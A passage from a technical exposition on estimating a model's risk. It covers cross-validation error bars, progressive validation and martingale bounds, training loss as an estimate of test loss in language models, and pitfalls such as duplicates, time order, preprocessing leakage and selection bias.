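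$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat R_K-\bar R)}{\sigma_v}\to N(0,1),\qquad \sigma_v^2=\mathrm{Var}(v(Z)).$$

They also prove that the ordinary variance of the $n$ held-out losses is a consistent estimate of $\sigma_v^2$, meaning their ratio tends to 1 as the sample grows. So the usual error bar for $\bar R$ is correct in large samples. If a classifier makes 40 mistakes on 200 mangoes, the 95% interval is $0.2\pm1.96\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/200}$, or 0.145 to 0.255.

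The main condition is *loss stability*. When one training mango is replaced with a fresh one, the mean squared change in the loss on a new mango minus the model's own risk must be much smaller than $\sigma_v^2/n$. (For the ordinary variance to be consistent, changes in the loss itself must also satisfy a mild condition.) Subtracting the risk makes loss stability easier to satisfy. If a change in the training data raises the model's loss on every mango equally, the estimate and $\bar R$ rise together, so the error bar need not account for this change, which a single run can't detect.

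Somebody who wants an interval for $r(t)$ does have to account for them. Austern and Zhou proved a central limit theorem for this target in 2020, and O'Connell and Speiser extend it to other ways of splitting the data. The variance is now $V_t/n$, so the usual formula misses

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau(Z))+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v(Z),\tau(Z))}n.$$

This can be positive or negative. It vanishes in large samples if the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the shopper reports, for example when she fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood and reports its log loss. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with the Brier score, it made up 45% of the first-order variance.

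Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on a particle physics data set and a flight delay data set. From each, they drew 500 training sets of each size, from 700 to 11,000 points, and used ten folds. The algorithms were random forests, neural networks and penalised linear or logistic regressions, with settings chosen to make them stable. Their intervals had close to 95% coverage even at 700 points and, in the two examples they show in detail, were narrower than all the alternatives. Uncorrected intervals from repeated random splits covered the target too rarely in every case. A guaranteed interval for ridge regression, based on a concentration inequality instead of a normal approximation, was at least 91 times as wide as theirs.

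Outside the stable settings, the interval can miss the true risk. For the majority rule on coin-flip labels, $\sigma_v^2$ is zero when the training set has an odd size, so the condition fails. If the sample is evenly split, every leave-one-out loss is 1, so their variance is zero and the 95% interval is the single number 1, although the true risk is 0.5.

### Comparing two similar models

People often use cross-validation to decide which of two algorithms is better. The same theorem applies if we replace each loss with the difference between the two algorithms' losses on the same mango. This removes the noise that the algorithms share, so the interval is usually much narrower. But we must now judge stability against a much smaller $\sigma_v^2$. When Bayle and colleagues weakened the penalty on their neural network and grew deeper trees in their random forest, the intervals for each algorithm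 alone remained good, but every test for an improvement between algorithms, except the one using a single hold-out, had a false positive rate above the intended 5%.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that this can happen with very simple models and unlimited data. They study the *Lasso*, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and compare two versions with slightly different penalties. They define *relative* loss stability as

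$$\frac{n\times\text{loss stability}}{\sigma_v^2},$$

where $n$ is now the size of each training set, and the central limit theorem requires this ratio to tend to zero. For either Lasso alone, it does. For the comparison, $\sigma_v^2$ shrinks like $1/n^2$ because the two models become more and more alike, but the loss stability shrinks no faster than $1/n^{2.5}$. The ratio therefore grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$.

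The problem comes from features that have no real effect. It is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a simpler relative of the Lasso that moves every least squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. The two models' estimates of a coefficient differ by a small fixed amount if it stays nonzero under both penalties, and agree if it is zero under both. An irrelevant feature's estimated coefficient often lies near the cutoff, so replacing one data point can make this difference appear or disappear. The chance of this is only of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the whole difference between the models is so small that these rare changes dominate the effect of replacing a point.

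Their simulations used ten features, six of them irrelevant, with normal noise and ten folds. The total sample size ranged from 100 to 100,000. The estimated variance of the comparison stayed below the true variance, so the intervals were too narrow, even as the sample grew. The same happened when an inner round of cross-validation chose the penalty. The problem did not occur with two ridge regressions whose penalties differed slightly, or with soft-thresholding when every feature had a real effect.

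Alternatively, the shopper can compute a 97.5% interval for each algorithm and combine them into a safe but wide interval for the difference. Its lower end is the first algorithm's lowest value minus the second's highest, and its upper end is the first's highest minus the second's lowest. If both separate intervals are valid, the combined interval contains the difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. For two classifiers with error rates of 0.20 and 0.21 on 200 mangoes, it runs from about −0.14 to 0.12. That is too wide to choose between them, because the calculation doesn't account for both algorithms tending to fail on the same mangoes. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether a narrower interval is possible when we know only that each algorithm is stable on its own.

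## Testing on each minibatch before training on it

Cross-validation requires training several models, which usually takes too much compute for a large neural network. But the standard way of training such a network already produces an estimate of its risk with almost no extra computation.

In *minibatch stochastic gradient descent*, the software shuffles the training data and divides it into small batches of $B$ points. At step $t$ it computes the current model's average loss on batch $t$,

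$$L_t=\frac1B\sum_{i\in\text{batch }t}\ell(h_t,Z_i).$$

The software then computes the gradient of this loss, which is the direction in which changing the model's weights increases the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to produce the next model, $h_{t+1}$. The *learning rate* controls the size of the step. One full pass through the data is an *epoch*. The software already needs $L_t$ to get the gradient, so recording it takes no extra computation.

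### A new hold-out set at every step

The model $h_t$ depends only on batches $1$ to $t-1$ and on random choices such as the starting weights. During the first epoch, batch $t$ contains only points that have had no influence on $h_t$. If the data are i.i.d., then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t\mid\text{past}]=R(h_t),$$

where "past" means everything that happened before the software read batch $t$. This is the hold-out argument again, with each batch serving as a hold-out set for one step and as training data afterwards.

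Testing on each fresh minibatch before training on it takes one training run, whereas leave-one-out takes $n$. The loss $L_t$ on batch $t$ is an unbiased estimate of the current model's risk, while leave-one-out is unbiased for $r(n-1)$, which is an average over training sets. Averaging over the earlier batches as well gives $\mathbb{E}[L_t]=r((t-1)B)$ for batch size $B$, the expected risk when training stops after $t-1$ batches. The losses from a single run therefore give a noisy estimate of the whole learning curve.

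The learning rule does not need to be stable. The parity rule, which predicts "good" if the number of good training mangoes is even, had a leave-one-out error of 0 or 1 on every sample of coin-flip labels. If the shopper instead uses this rule to predict each mango from the ones she ate before it, each prediction is wrong with probability one half regardless of the earlier labels, because the mango's label is a new coin flip. Over 200 mangoes, her error rate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.035, the same as it would have on an independent test set of 200.

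The sequence of losses also helps with the modular sums, where ten-fold cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.99 for a final model with a risk of 0. An algorithm that learns 190 unknown weights is almost always wrong on its first 190 predictions and almost always right afterwards. The average loss over all 200 points is still about 0.94, but the last few losses are almost all 0, which shows that the algorithm has found the sum.

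For an infinite exchangeable sequence, the expectation of $L_t$ given $F$ and the past is $R_F(h_t)$. In a finite crate, $L_t$ still has expectation $r((t-1)B)$, but given the past it may be a biased estimate of the current model's risk.

### Why the errors are uncorrelated

The error of the estimate at step $t$ is $D_t=L_t-R(h_t)$. Its expectation given the past is zero, so the running total $D_1+\dots+D_t$ is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where he can choose each stake based on earlier rounds but cannot make the next round favourable on average.

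Take two steps $s<t$. By the time the software reads batch $t$, the value of $D_s$ is already fixed, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D_sD_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_s\,\mathbb{E}[D_t\mid\text{past}]\big]=\mathbb{E}[D_s\cdot0]=0.$$

The errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. They need not be independent, because an unlucky early batch can produce a bad model whose later losses vary more.

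In K-fold cross-validation, two mangoes in different folds help to predict each other, which makes their losses correlated. Here only the earlier mango helps to predict the later one. Suppose the shopper predicts each weight by the average of all earlier ones, and the weights have variance 1. For $i<j$, the covariance of the two prediction errors contains $-\frac1{j-1}$, because weight $i$ is part of the average that predicts weight $j$. This is canceled by a second term, $+\frac1{j-1}$, which arises because the averages that predict the two weights overlap, so the covariance is zero.

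With ten normal weights, we can compare this procedure with an ordinary hold-out. Both start by training on five weights and test on the other five:

| Method | Expected estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on five, test on five | 1.200 | 0.640 |
| Add each weight to the training set after testing on it | 1.149 | 0.529 |

The second method gives a lower estimate on average because its later predictions use up to nine weights. The estimate also has lower variance, partly because the test losses no longer share a single model's error.

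The martingale argument still holds when a practitioner makes decisions during training. She can lower the learning rate whenever the losses stop falling, because that decision depends only on earlier batches and the next batch is still new. But the lowest loss is not an unbiased estimate of the risk. If the risk stays constant and the batch losses are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 1,000 losses is on average about 0.16 below the risk. If she stops at a record low, the loss on the next unused batch is an unbiased estimate of the risk of the model she keeps.

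### Progressive validation

Blum and colleagues introduced *progressive validation* in the same 1999 paper as their K-fold theorem. They train on some initial data, then go through $T$ test points, scoring each with the current model before adding it to the training set. This gives models $h_1,\dots,h_T$ and the estimate

$$\hat R_P=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_t,$$

where each $L_t$ is now the loss on one point. The target is the average risk $R_P=\frac1T\sum_t R(h_t)$. This is also the risk of a randomised predictor that picks one of the $T$ models anew for each prediction.

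Their Theorem 5 compares $\hat R_P$ with the estimate $\hat R'_P$ from testing the randomised predictor on $T$ additional points:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat R_P-R_P)^2\le\mathbb{E}(\hat R'_P-R_P)^2.$$

For the left-hand side, the errors are uncorrelated and $L_t$ has conditional mean $R(h_t)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat R_P-R_P)^2=\frac1{T^2}\sum_t\mathbb{E}[D_t^2]=\frac1{T^2}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[L_t^2-R(h_t)^2\big].$$

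On an additional point, the randomised predictor uses each model with probability $1/T$. Its loss therefore has mean $R_P$ given the models, and its expected square is the average of the expected squares above. The $T$ additional losses are independent given the models, so

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat R'_P-R_P)^2=\frac1{T^2}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[L_t^2-R_P^2\big].$$

An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so $\sum_tR(h_t)^2\ge T R_P^2$, which proves the theorem.

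Progressive validation does better because it tests every model exactly once, whereas the random choice may test one model three times and another not at all. If 50 models have a risk of 0.5 and the next 50 have a risk of 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.0017 for progressive validation and 0.0021 for 100 additional test points. Blum and colleagues note that their argument does not extend to higher powers of the error.

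Their Theorem 4 limits the probability of a large error. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\hat R_P\ge R_P+a)\le e^{-2a^2T},$$

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. This is Hoeffding's inequality for $T$ independent test points. The proof begins with a standard lemma: if a variable has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, then the expectation of $e^{\lambda D}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Given the past, $D_t$ satisfies both conditions. We can apply the lemma to the last error first and work backwards:

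$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(D_1+\dots+D_T)}=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(D_1+\dots+D_{T-1})}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_T}\mid\text{past}]\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(D_1+\dots+D_{T-1})}\le\dots\le e^{T\lambda^2/8}.$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches $aT$ is at most $e^{T\lambda^2/8-\lambda aT}$, and setting $\lambda=4a$ gives the result. With 200 mangoes, the estimate is too high by 0.1 or more with probability at most 1.8%. For batches of $B$ points, the same proof applies point by point, with $TB$ replacing $T$ in the exponent.

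So progressive validation has the guarantees of a hold-out set while also using the test points for training. A model picked at random from the sequence has trained on about half of them. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a web page on this line of research, also points out this advantage.

Blum and colleagues tested progressive validation on artificial data with 1,000 true-or-false features, one of which always matched the label. Their algorithm discarded every feature that had disagreed with a training label and took a majority vote of the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant features, so on average 31 are left after five examples, two after nine and almost none after fourteen. Progressive validation with 15 examples (five for initial training and ten for testing) gave a more accurate predictor and a more accurate estimate than a hold-out with 19 (nine for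 training and ten for testing). A few extra training examples make a large difference on this problem, which favors progressive validation, and Blum and colleagues say that the size of the improvement depends on the algorithm.

Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, tightened Theorem 4 by treating the learning algorithm as an opponent in a game. Before each test, the opponent chooses the current model's probability of error, $p$. It wins if, after $n$ rounds, the sum of these probabilities exceeds the number of observed errors by at least $x$. Its best chance of winning is

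$$g_n(x)=\max_p\big[p\,g_{n-1}(x+1-p)+(1-p)\,g_{n-1}(x-p)\big],$$

where $g_0(x)$ is 1 if $x\le0$ and 0 otherwise. With one round and $x$ between 0 and 1, the opponent should choose $p=x$, and it wins with probability $1-x$. A second version also keeps track of the number of errors. It gives intervals only somewhat wider than the exact binomial interval for a fixed model, and clearly narrower than the earlier bounds.

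### From a sequence of models to one

A shopper usually wants one model, but the theorems concern the average risk of the whole sequence. Kääriäinen and Langford use unlabelled data to get from that average to a bound on the final model's risk. The final model can be wrong only where the randomised predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. If the randomised predictor's risk is at most 0.12 and they disagree on 3% of mangoes, the final model's risk is at most 0.15. The shopper can estimate the disagreement without labels, and so without eating more mangoes, but she has to allow for sampling error.

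*Online-to-batch conversion* turns a guarantee about a sequence of predictions into a bound on risk. Suppose an algorithm's total loss on any sequence of $T$ points exceeds the total loss of any fixed candidate $h$ by at most $\mathrm{Reg}_T$, its *regret*. Apply this to the candidate $h^*$ with the lowest risk and take expectations. The left-hand side becomes $T\,\mathbb{E}[R_P]$ by the sequential argument, and the total loss of $h^*$ becomes $T\,R(h^*)$. So

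$$\mathbb{E}[R_P]\le R(h^*)+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}T.$$

The voting algorithm from the experiment is a simple example. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining features were wrong, and the algorithm eliminates them. Starting from 1,000 features, the vote can be wrong at most nine times before only the correct feature remains. After 200 points, the expected average risk of the sequence is therefore at most $\frac9{200}=0.045$, whatever the distribution of the features. Blum and colleagues trace the martingale argument behind such conversions to a 1989 paper by Littlestone.

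Gradient descent has a regret bound too, if the loss is a convex function of the weights $w$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $w^*$ the best weights. Each update gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

By convexity, $L_t(w_t)-L_t(w^*)\le g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$. If the starting weights are at distance $d$ from $w^*$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, adding up all $T$ steps gives

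$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{d^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2T}2.$$

The learning rate $\eta=d/(G\sqrt T)$ makes this $dG\sqrt T$. Because the loss is convex, the model with the average of all the weight vectors has a risk no higher than the average risk of the sequence. Its expected risk is therefore within $dG/\sqrt T$ of the lowest possible. With $d=G=1$ and 10,000 steps, that is 0.01, regardless of the number of features. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this bound does not apply to it, but $L_t$ is still unbiased.

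### Prequential and rolling validation

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1984 for judging statistical models by their successive predictions, each made before its outcome is known. He called the approach *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". With the log loss, the total is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole sequence. For example, if a shopper uses the correct probability for each draw from the Pólya urn, she gives the sequence white, white, black probability $\frac1{12}$, and her losses add up to $\ln2+\ln\frac32+\ln4=\ln12\approx2.48$. The other two orders give the same total, because her probabilities are exchangeable.

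For a Bayesian model, the probability of the whole data set is its *marginal likelihood*, a standard criterion for choosing between models. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) relates this quantity to training speed. Its negative logarithm is the area under the curve of the model's losses on successive data points, so a model that needs fewer points to predict well scores better. In one test, 30 linear models used between one and 30 features, and only the first 15 features were informative. The marginal likelihood and Lyle's estimates of it, which use losses recorded during training, were all highest for the model with 15 features.

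Lyle also ranked neural networks by the sum of their training losses. For architectures from the NASBench-201 benchmark, this ranking changed less from epoch to epoch than the ranking by validation accuracy, because an epoch's training loss averages over many models and batches. She warns that the connection no longer holds when the networks differ in regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

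Summing the losses over the whole run also favours models that learn quickly over models that end up better. Lei's *rolling validation*, an online version of leave-one-out for comparing algorithms as data arrive, can give later losses more weight than early ones. This brings the score closer to the current model's risk, but the score then effectively depends on fewer points.

### Reading the loss before the update

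The unbiasedness argument fails if the software updates the model on a batch before scoring it. Suppose a model predicts the same weight $w$ for every mango, where $w$ equals the true mean and the weights have variance 1. Before the update, the expected squared error on the next mango is 1, equal to the risk. With $\eta=0.1$, one gradient step moves $w$ a fifth of the way towards that mango's weight. The error on this mango shrinks by a fifth, so its expected square falls to 0.64. But the step also moves $w$ off the true mean, so the new model's expected risk is 1.04.

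To find the size of this effect in general, let $g$ be the gradient on the batch and $G$ the gradient of the population risk. A small step lowers the loss on its own batch by about $\eta\|g\|^2$ and lowers the risk by about $\eta\,g\cdot G$. Since $g$ has mean $G$, the expected difference is

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-\|G\|^2\big)=\eta V,$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the batch gradient. In the example $V=4$, which gives the gap of 0.4 exactly. With 100 mangoes per batch, the gap would be 0.004. Like the optimism of the training error, it arises because the same noise influences both the model and its score.

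Lyle measured the effect in several neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. After each step, she recorded the change in loss on the batch just used, on a larger part of the training set and on a validation set. The change on the batch just used was far larger than the other two, which were nearly the same. *Inherent Noise in Gradient Based Methods* (2020) compares gradients in a fully connected network and a ResNet-18. A step usually made more first-order progress on its own batch than on recent or long-past batches, because the batch's gradient agreed more with itself than with theirs. Part of that gain was lost because changes to different weights reduced the loss less together than separately.

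Most software records the loss before the update, since that is when it computes the gradient. But the recorded loss may still not be directly comparable with a test loss. If dropout is on, it is the loss of a network with random parts missing. It may also include a penalty on the weights, which has to be subtracted.

### The cost of smoothing

The loss on one batch is noisy, so people average it over many steps. The average then includes losses of older models, which are usually worse. If the risk falls by 0.0001 per step, the losses from the last 1,000 steps are 499.5 steps old on average, so their average is about 0.05 too high for the newest model scored.

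For a window of $W$ steps, a fall of $s$ per step and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per batch, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}W+\frac{s^2W^2}4,$$

which is lowest at $W=(2\sigma^2/s^2)^{1/3}$. With $s=0.0001$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the best window is about 80 steps:

| Steps averaged | Bias from older models | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
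| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.050 |

Averaging the loss over 1,000 steps is no more accurate here than using the loss on a single batch, although the curve looks much smoother. Late in training, when the loss may fall by only 0.000001 per step, the best averaging window is about 1,700 steps.

Averaging over a window centred on the step of interest removes most of the bias, because the better models after that step offset the worse ones before it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used a window extending 5% of the step number in each direction, so the value at step 10,000 was the average over steps 9,500 to 10,500. A centred window can't be used at the end of a run because there are no later steps.

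Their software also recorded the training loss only as an average over every 20 steps, which reflects the model about ten steps earlier. They shifted the curve by ten steps to correct for this and found the correction quite important early in training. If the loss is falling by 0.01 per step, a ten-step lag makes the recorded loss 0.1 too high.

### Training loss as test loss in language models

Developers of language models often have more text than a model can process in one training run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to work out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. In a footnote, they say they used the smoothed training loss because it is "an unbiased estimate of the test loss" when the training run uses fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than the corpus contains.

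The sequential argument supports using the unsmoothed loss on each batch, measured before training on it, as an estimate of population risk. It requires that the software never draw the same text twice, which a large corpus makes possible but doesn't guarantee, and that the test text come from the same mixture of sources as the training text.

Porian and colleagues checked the practice by training models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and comparing their smoothed training loss with the loss on 160 million held-out tokens. The two losses agreed to within roughly the sampling error of the held-out loss, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. For experiments without a held-out measurement at the right step, they used the training loss instead. Because the held-out tokens came from the same collections as the training text, the comparison could not detect documents with copies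 in both.

A loss measured partway through a training run is a fair estimate for the unfinished model, but it overestimates the loss that a shorter, properly planned run would achieve. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a planned number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that when a run is planned for 130 billion tokens, the loss measured much earlier is higher than that of a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point.

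Hoffmann and colleagues thought this helped to explain why an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended much larger models for a given computing budget. Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by planning the schedule separately for each budget. The exponent for how the best model size grows with computing power fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 0.50. Most of the disagreement had other causes, including how the two studies counted computation.

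Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, cite the Chinchilla paper for the same use of training loss, and their numbers show what can go wrong. They trained one model design with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The lowest smoothed training loss was 2.279 and the lowest validation loss was 2.038, both at a learning rate of 0.00195 and a batch size of 393,216 tokens. (The caption of their figure labels the two panels the other way round from the text, so the two values may be swapped.)

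The difference of 0.241 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 27% higher on one set than on the other. The difference is over 100 times the sampling error in Porian and colleagues' experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the validation set was of similar size. Dropout can't explain the difference because Li and colleagues did not use it. The learning rate was very low at the end of training, when the loss usually changes too slowly for smoothing to matter this much. If the text has the values the right way round, memorisation can't explain the difference either, because it would make the training loss lower than the validation loss.

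The most likely explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of text. The training data mixed web pages, mathematics and code, and a validation set with more predictable text would have a lower loss under the same model. The training loss could then be an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text from the training mixture and still be a poor estimate of the validation loss. If the values are swapped, harder validation text or memorisation could explain the difference.

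Li and colleagues wanted to choose settings, and a constant difference between the two losses doesn't affect that choice. Both losses selected the same settings and had similar patterns across the other combinations. This agreement is useful evidence, but unbiasedness doesn't guarantee it when the two datasets differ, because a setting that helps with code might help less with web pages. The learning rates they tried were also about 41% apart, so they could have missed a small shift in the best value.

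### A second pass over the data

After the first epoch, the model has already trained on every batch it is tested on. Given the past, each batch is no longer random, so its loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of $R(h_t)$. For example, if the labels were coin flips, one-nearest-neighbour would make no mistakes on the second pass, although its risk would still be 0.5.

Neural networks may forget much of a batch before they see it again, so the bias can be small. Lyle conjectures that, even after several epochs, the effect of one batch's update on another training batch's loss estimates its effect on validation loss with little bias relative to the noise. Her measurements on CIFAR-10 support this, but they measure the change in loss at each step, and small biases can add up over many steps. A bias of 0.00001 per step, far too small to detect in one update, would become 0.5 after 50,000 steps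 if it always had the same sign.

Repetition can also happen by accident. Porian and colleagues report that two software problems caused some of their runs to repeat data, up to ten times in the search for good settings and up to four times in some larger runs on the OpenWebText2 dataset. They verified that their main experiments, on the larger RefinedWeb dataset, did not repeat data. They expected little effect on their results because Muennighoff and colleagues had found that four repetitions only marginally affected performance. But that finding is about model performance, and a model can perform almost as well as one trained on new text and still have a training loss that is too low to be an accurate estimate of its population risk.

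Some developers repeat data deliberately. In 2023, Meta trained its first Llama models on most of their text only once, but went through Wikipedia and its book collections about twice. The pressure to repeat data has grown as training runs have become larger. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a run of that length would take 25 passes through the 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. The companies that train the leading models of 2026 seldom publish such details, so it is hard to say how common repeated passes are among those models.

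Partial repetition can bias the loss without any visible sign. If a tenth of the tokens in each batch are repeats and their loss is 0.1 lower than it would be on new text, the average is 0.01 too low. That is at least five times the sampling error of Porian and colleagues' held-out set. A developer who knows which documents are repeats can record their loss separately and estimate the risk from only the new ones. Within a single source, such as Wikipedia, the difference between the two averages also shows how much the model has memorised.

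## When held-out points do not stand in for future ones

### Copies and groups

Repeated records can make a held-out loss too low, just as repeated text can make a language model's training loss too low. Suppose half of all mangoes are good, whatever they look like. The shopper has 1,000 records, but a clerk entered 200 of the mangoes twice, so 400 of the records form copied pairs. Her algorithm memorises its training records and guesses "good" for any mango that doesn't exactly match one of them.

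When she leaves out one of the 400 paired records, its copy is still in the training set, so the model predicts it correctly. On the other 600 records the model guesses and is wrong half the time. The leave-one-out error therefore averages $0.6\times0.5=0.30$. On new mangoes the model always guesses, so its risk is 0.50.

After a shuffle the 1,000 records are exchangeable with one another, and 0.30 is the correct error for one more record from a file in which 40% of records have a copy. The premise that fails is that a fresh mango is exchangeable with the records, since it has no copy among them. Using fewer folds reduces the error, but only because copies then land in the same fold more often:

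| Method | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 |
| Ten random folds | 0.32 |
| Two random folds | 0.40 |
| Leaving out both copies together | 0.50 |

Deleting one record from each pair would also give 0.50, and is the better repair when the copies are a clerk's mistake. Leaving out whole groups suits records that are related but not identical, such as several photographs of one mango. Because both records in a pair have the same loss, the estimate of 0.50 from all 1,000 records is only as precise as one from about 714 independent records.

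The swap argument works for groups if the groups are exchangeable. Leaving out each of five hospitals in turn gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk at a new hospital for a model trained on four. However, five hospitals provide only five observations of how much hospitals differ. If a model's error rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 between hospitals, the average over five hospitals has a standard deviation of about 0.045 from this variation alone, however many patients each hospital has.

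Leaving out groups can also make the estimate too high. If a fifth of the shopper's future mangoes will exactly match old records, the memoriser's risk is 0.40, so neither 0.30 nor 0.50 is right. She has to decide what share of future cases will come from groups she already knows.

### Time order

A held-out loss can be a biased estimate of future loss when the order of the points carries information, because future points always come at the end. Dependence alone does not cause this bias. For example, if a wet season makes every mango heavier, their weights are dependent but still exchangeable.

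Suppose the price of mangoes changes each day by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of earlier changes. An algorithm predicts a missing day's price by averaging the prices on the nearest recorded days before and after it, or by copying the nearest price if all the recorded days are on one side. If we leave out a day in the middle of the records, the error is half the difference between two successive price changes, which has variance $\frac12$. With 100 days of prices, the expected leave-one-out squared error is 0.51. But tomorrow's price has a recorded neighbour on only one side, so its expected squared error is 1, and for a forecast seven days ahead it is 7.

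She can fix this by predicting each day from earlier days alone, which gives an average of 1. To evaluate forecasts made a week ahead, she should also drop the six days just before the one she predicts.

Progressive validation already works this way, and part of its guarantee holds without exchangeability. Let $R_t$ be the expected loss at step $t$ given the past. Then $L_t-R_t$ has mean zero given the past, by definition, and the proof of the exponential bound used no other property of the errors. With 200 predictions and losses between 0 and 1, the average observed loss is still within 0.1 of the average of the $R_t$ at least 96% of the time.

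That average describes the steps already taken. If the shopper's error rate was 0.1 in spring and 0.3 in summer, her average over the two seasons is close to 0.2, which could be too low or too high for autumn. Giving recent losses more weight helps if the change is gradual, but it makes the estimate noisier, and she still has to assume something about how autumn resembles summer.

If dependence between days fades quickly, some people also leave out a buffer of days on either side of the test day. When days more than a week apart are independent, a one-week buffer makes the test day independent of the training data. The resulting estimate is for the error on a day far from any training day, so it is usually too high for someone who only wants to predict tomorrow.

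### Preprocessing with the held-out points

A shopper can leave out each mango when she trains her model but still have used it earlier to prepare the data. Suppose she has 50 mangoes with coin-flip labels and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each, all unrelated to quality. She keeps only the fact that agrees with the label most often, and predicts "good" whenever that fact is true. On average, this fact agrees with 36.3 of the 50 labels.

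If she now runs leave-one-out on the reduced data, no further learning takes place, and the error is the share of disagreements, about 0.27, while the true risk is 0.5. The estimate is too low because all 50 labels, including each held-out one, helped to choose the fact. She can fix this by searching all 1,000 facts again each time she leaves out a mango. The swap argument then guarantees an expected error of 0.5.

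A leave-one-out estimate can use a held-out mango's features, without its label, if the predictor will use each new mango's features in the same way. The one-inclusion graph uses the new mango's features to make its prediction, and its leave-one-out guarantee still holds because it treats every held-out mango the same way. Similarly, a shopper who will recompute her colour scale each time a new mango arrives may include the held-out mango when she computes the scale, but if she will fix the scale once, she should compute it without the held-out mango.

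### Picking the lowest of many estimates

Suppose 20 models all have a risk of 0.2, and the shopper tests each on 400 held-out mangoes. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.02. She keeps the model with the lowest estimate and reports that estimate.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Her number is therefore about 0.037 too low, although there is nothing wrong with any single estimate. More candidates make it worse, but slowly:

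| Equally good models | Average error of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.011 |
| 20 | −0.037 |
| 100 | −0.050 |
| 1,000 | −0.065 |

In practice people test all their models on the same points, so a set of unusually easy mangoes lowers every estimate together. If the errors in each pair of estimates have correlation 0.75, the selection bias for 20 models falls by half, to about 0.019. The bias is also close to zero when one model is far better than the others, since luck then hardly affects the choice. Picking the model with the lowest estimate is still sensible, but to report that model's risk, the shopper needs mangoes that were not used to choose it.

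*Nested cross-validation* tests a selected model on points that played no part in selecting it, without setting aside a separate test set. Someone choosing among ten settings divides her data into, say, five outer folds and leaves one out. Within the other four, she runs ordinary five-fold cross-validation for each setting, picks the setting with the lowest error, and trains a model with it on all four. She scores that model on the outer fold she left out, then repeats the procedure for the other outer folds. This takes $5\times(5\times10+1)=255$ training runs.

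Tuning may produce different settings in different outer folds. This doesn't undermine the estimate, because it applies to the whole procedure of tuning and then training, and its only bias comes from the smaller training sets. To get the model she will use, the analyst runs the tuning once more on all her data.

Wang and Zou's honest leave-one-out is nested cross-validation with one point in every inner and outer fold. Its strongest competitor in their experiments was the *.632+ estimator*, a bootstrap method. A bootstrap sample is $n$ draws with replacement from the data, so it misses about 36.8% of the points, and a model trained on it can be tested on those. The original .632 estimator adds 0.632 times this held-out error to 0.368 times the training error. One-nearest-neighbour on coin-flip labels has zero training error and a true error of 0.5, so the estimate is $0.632\times0.5=0.316$,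 which is much too low. The .632+ estimator compares the gap between the held-out and training errors with the largest gap that overfitting could produce, and shifts weight to the held-out error as the gap approaches that limit. In this example it gives exactly 0.5.

In Wang and Zou's simulations, the honest estimate had a lower root mean squared error than .632+ at 200 and 300 points. They also drew training sets of 100 to 300 points from covtype, a data set with 495,141 records, and measured each tuned classifier's true error on the remaining records. On covtype, the honest estimate was again nearly unbiased, but .632+ had the lowest root mean squared error. An earlier correction, which adds an estimate of the selection bias to the lowest error, added far too much in both experiments. The case for nesting is therefore strongest when bias does harm, such as when comparing a heavily tuned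 model with one that needed no tuning.

### A different population

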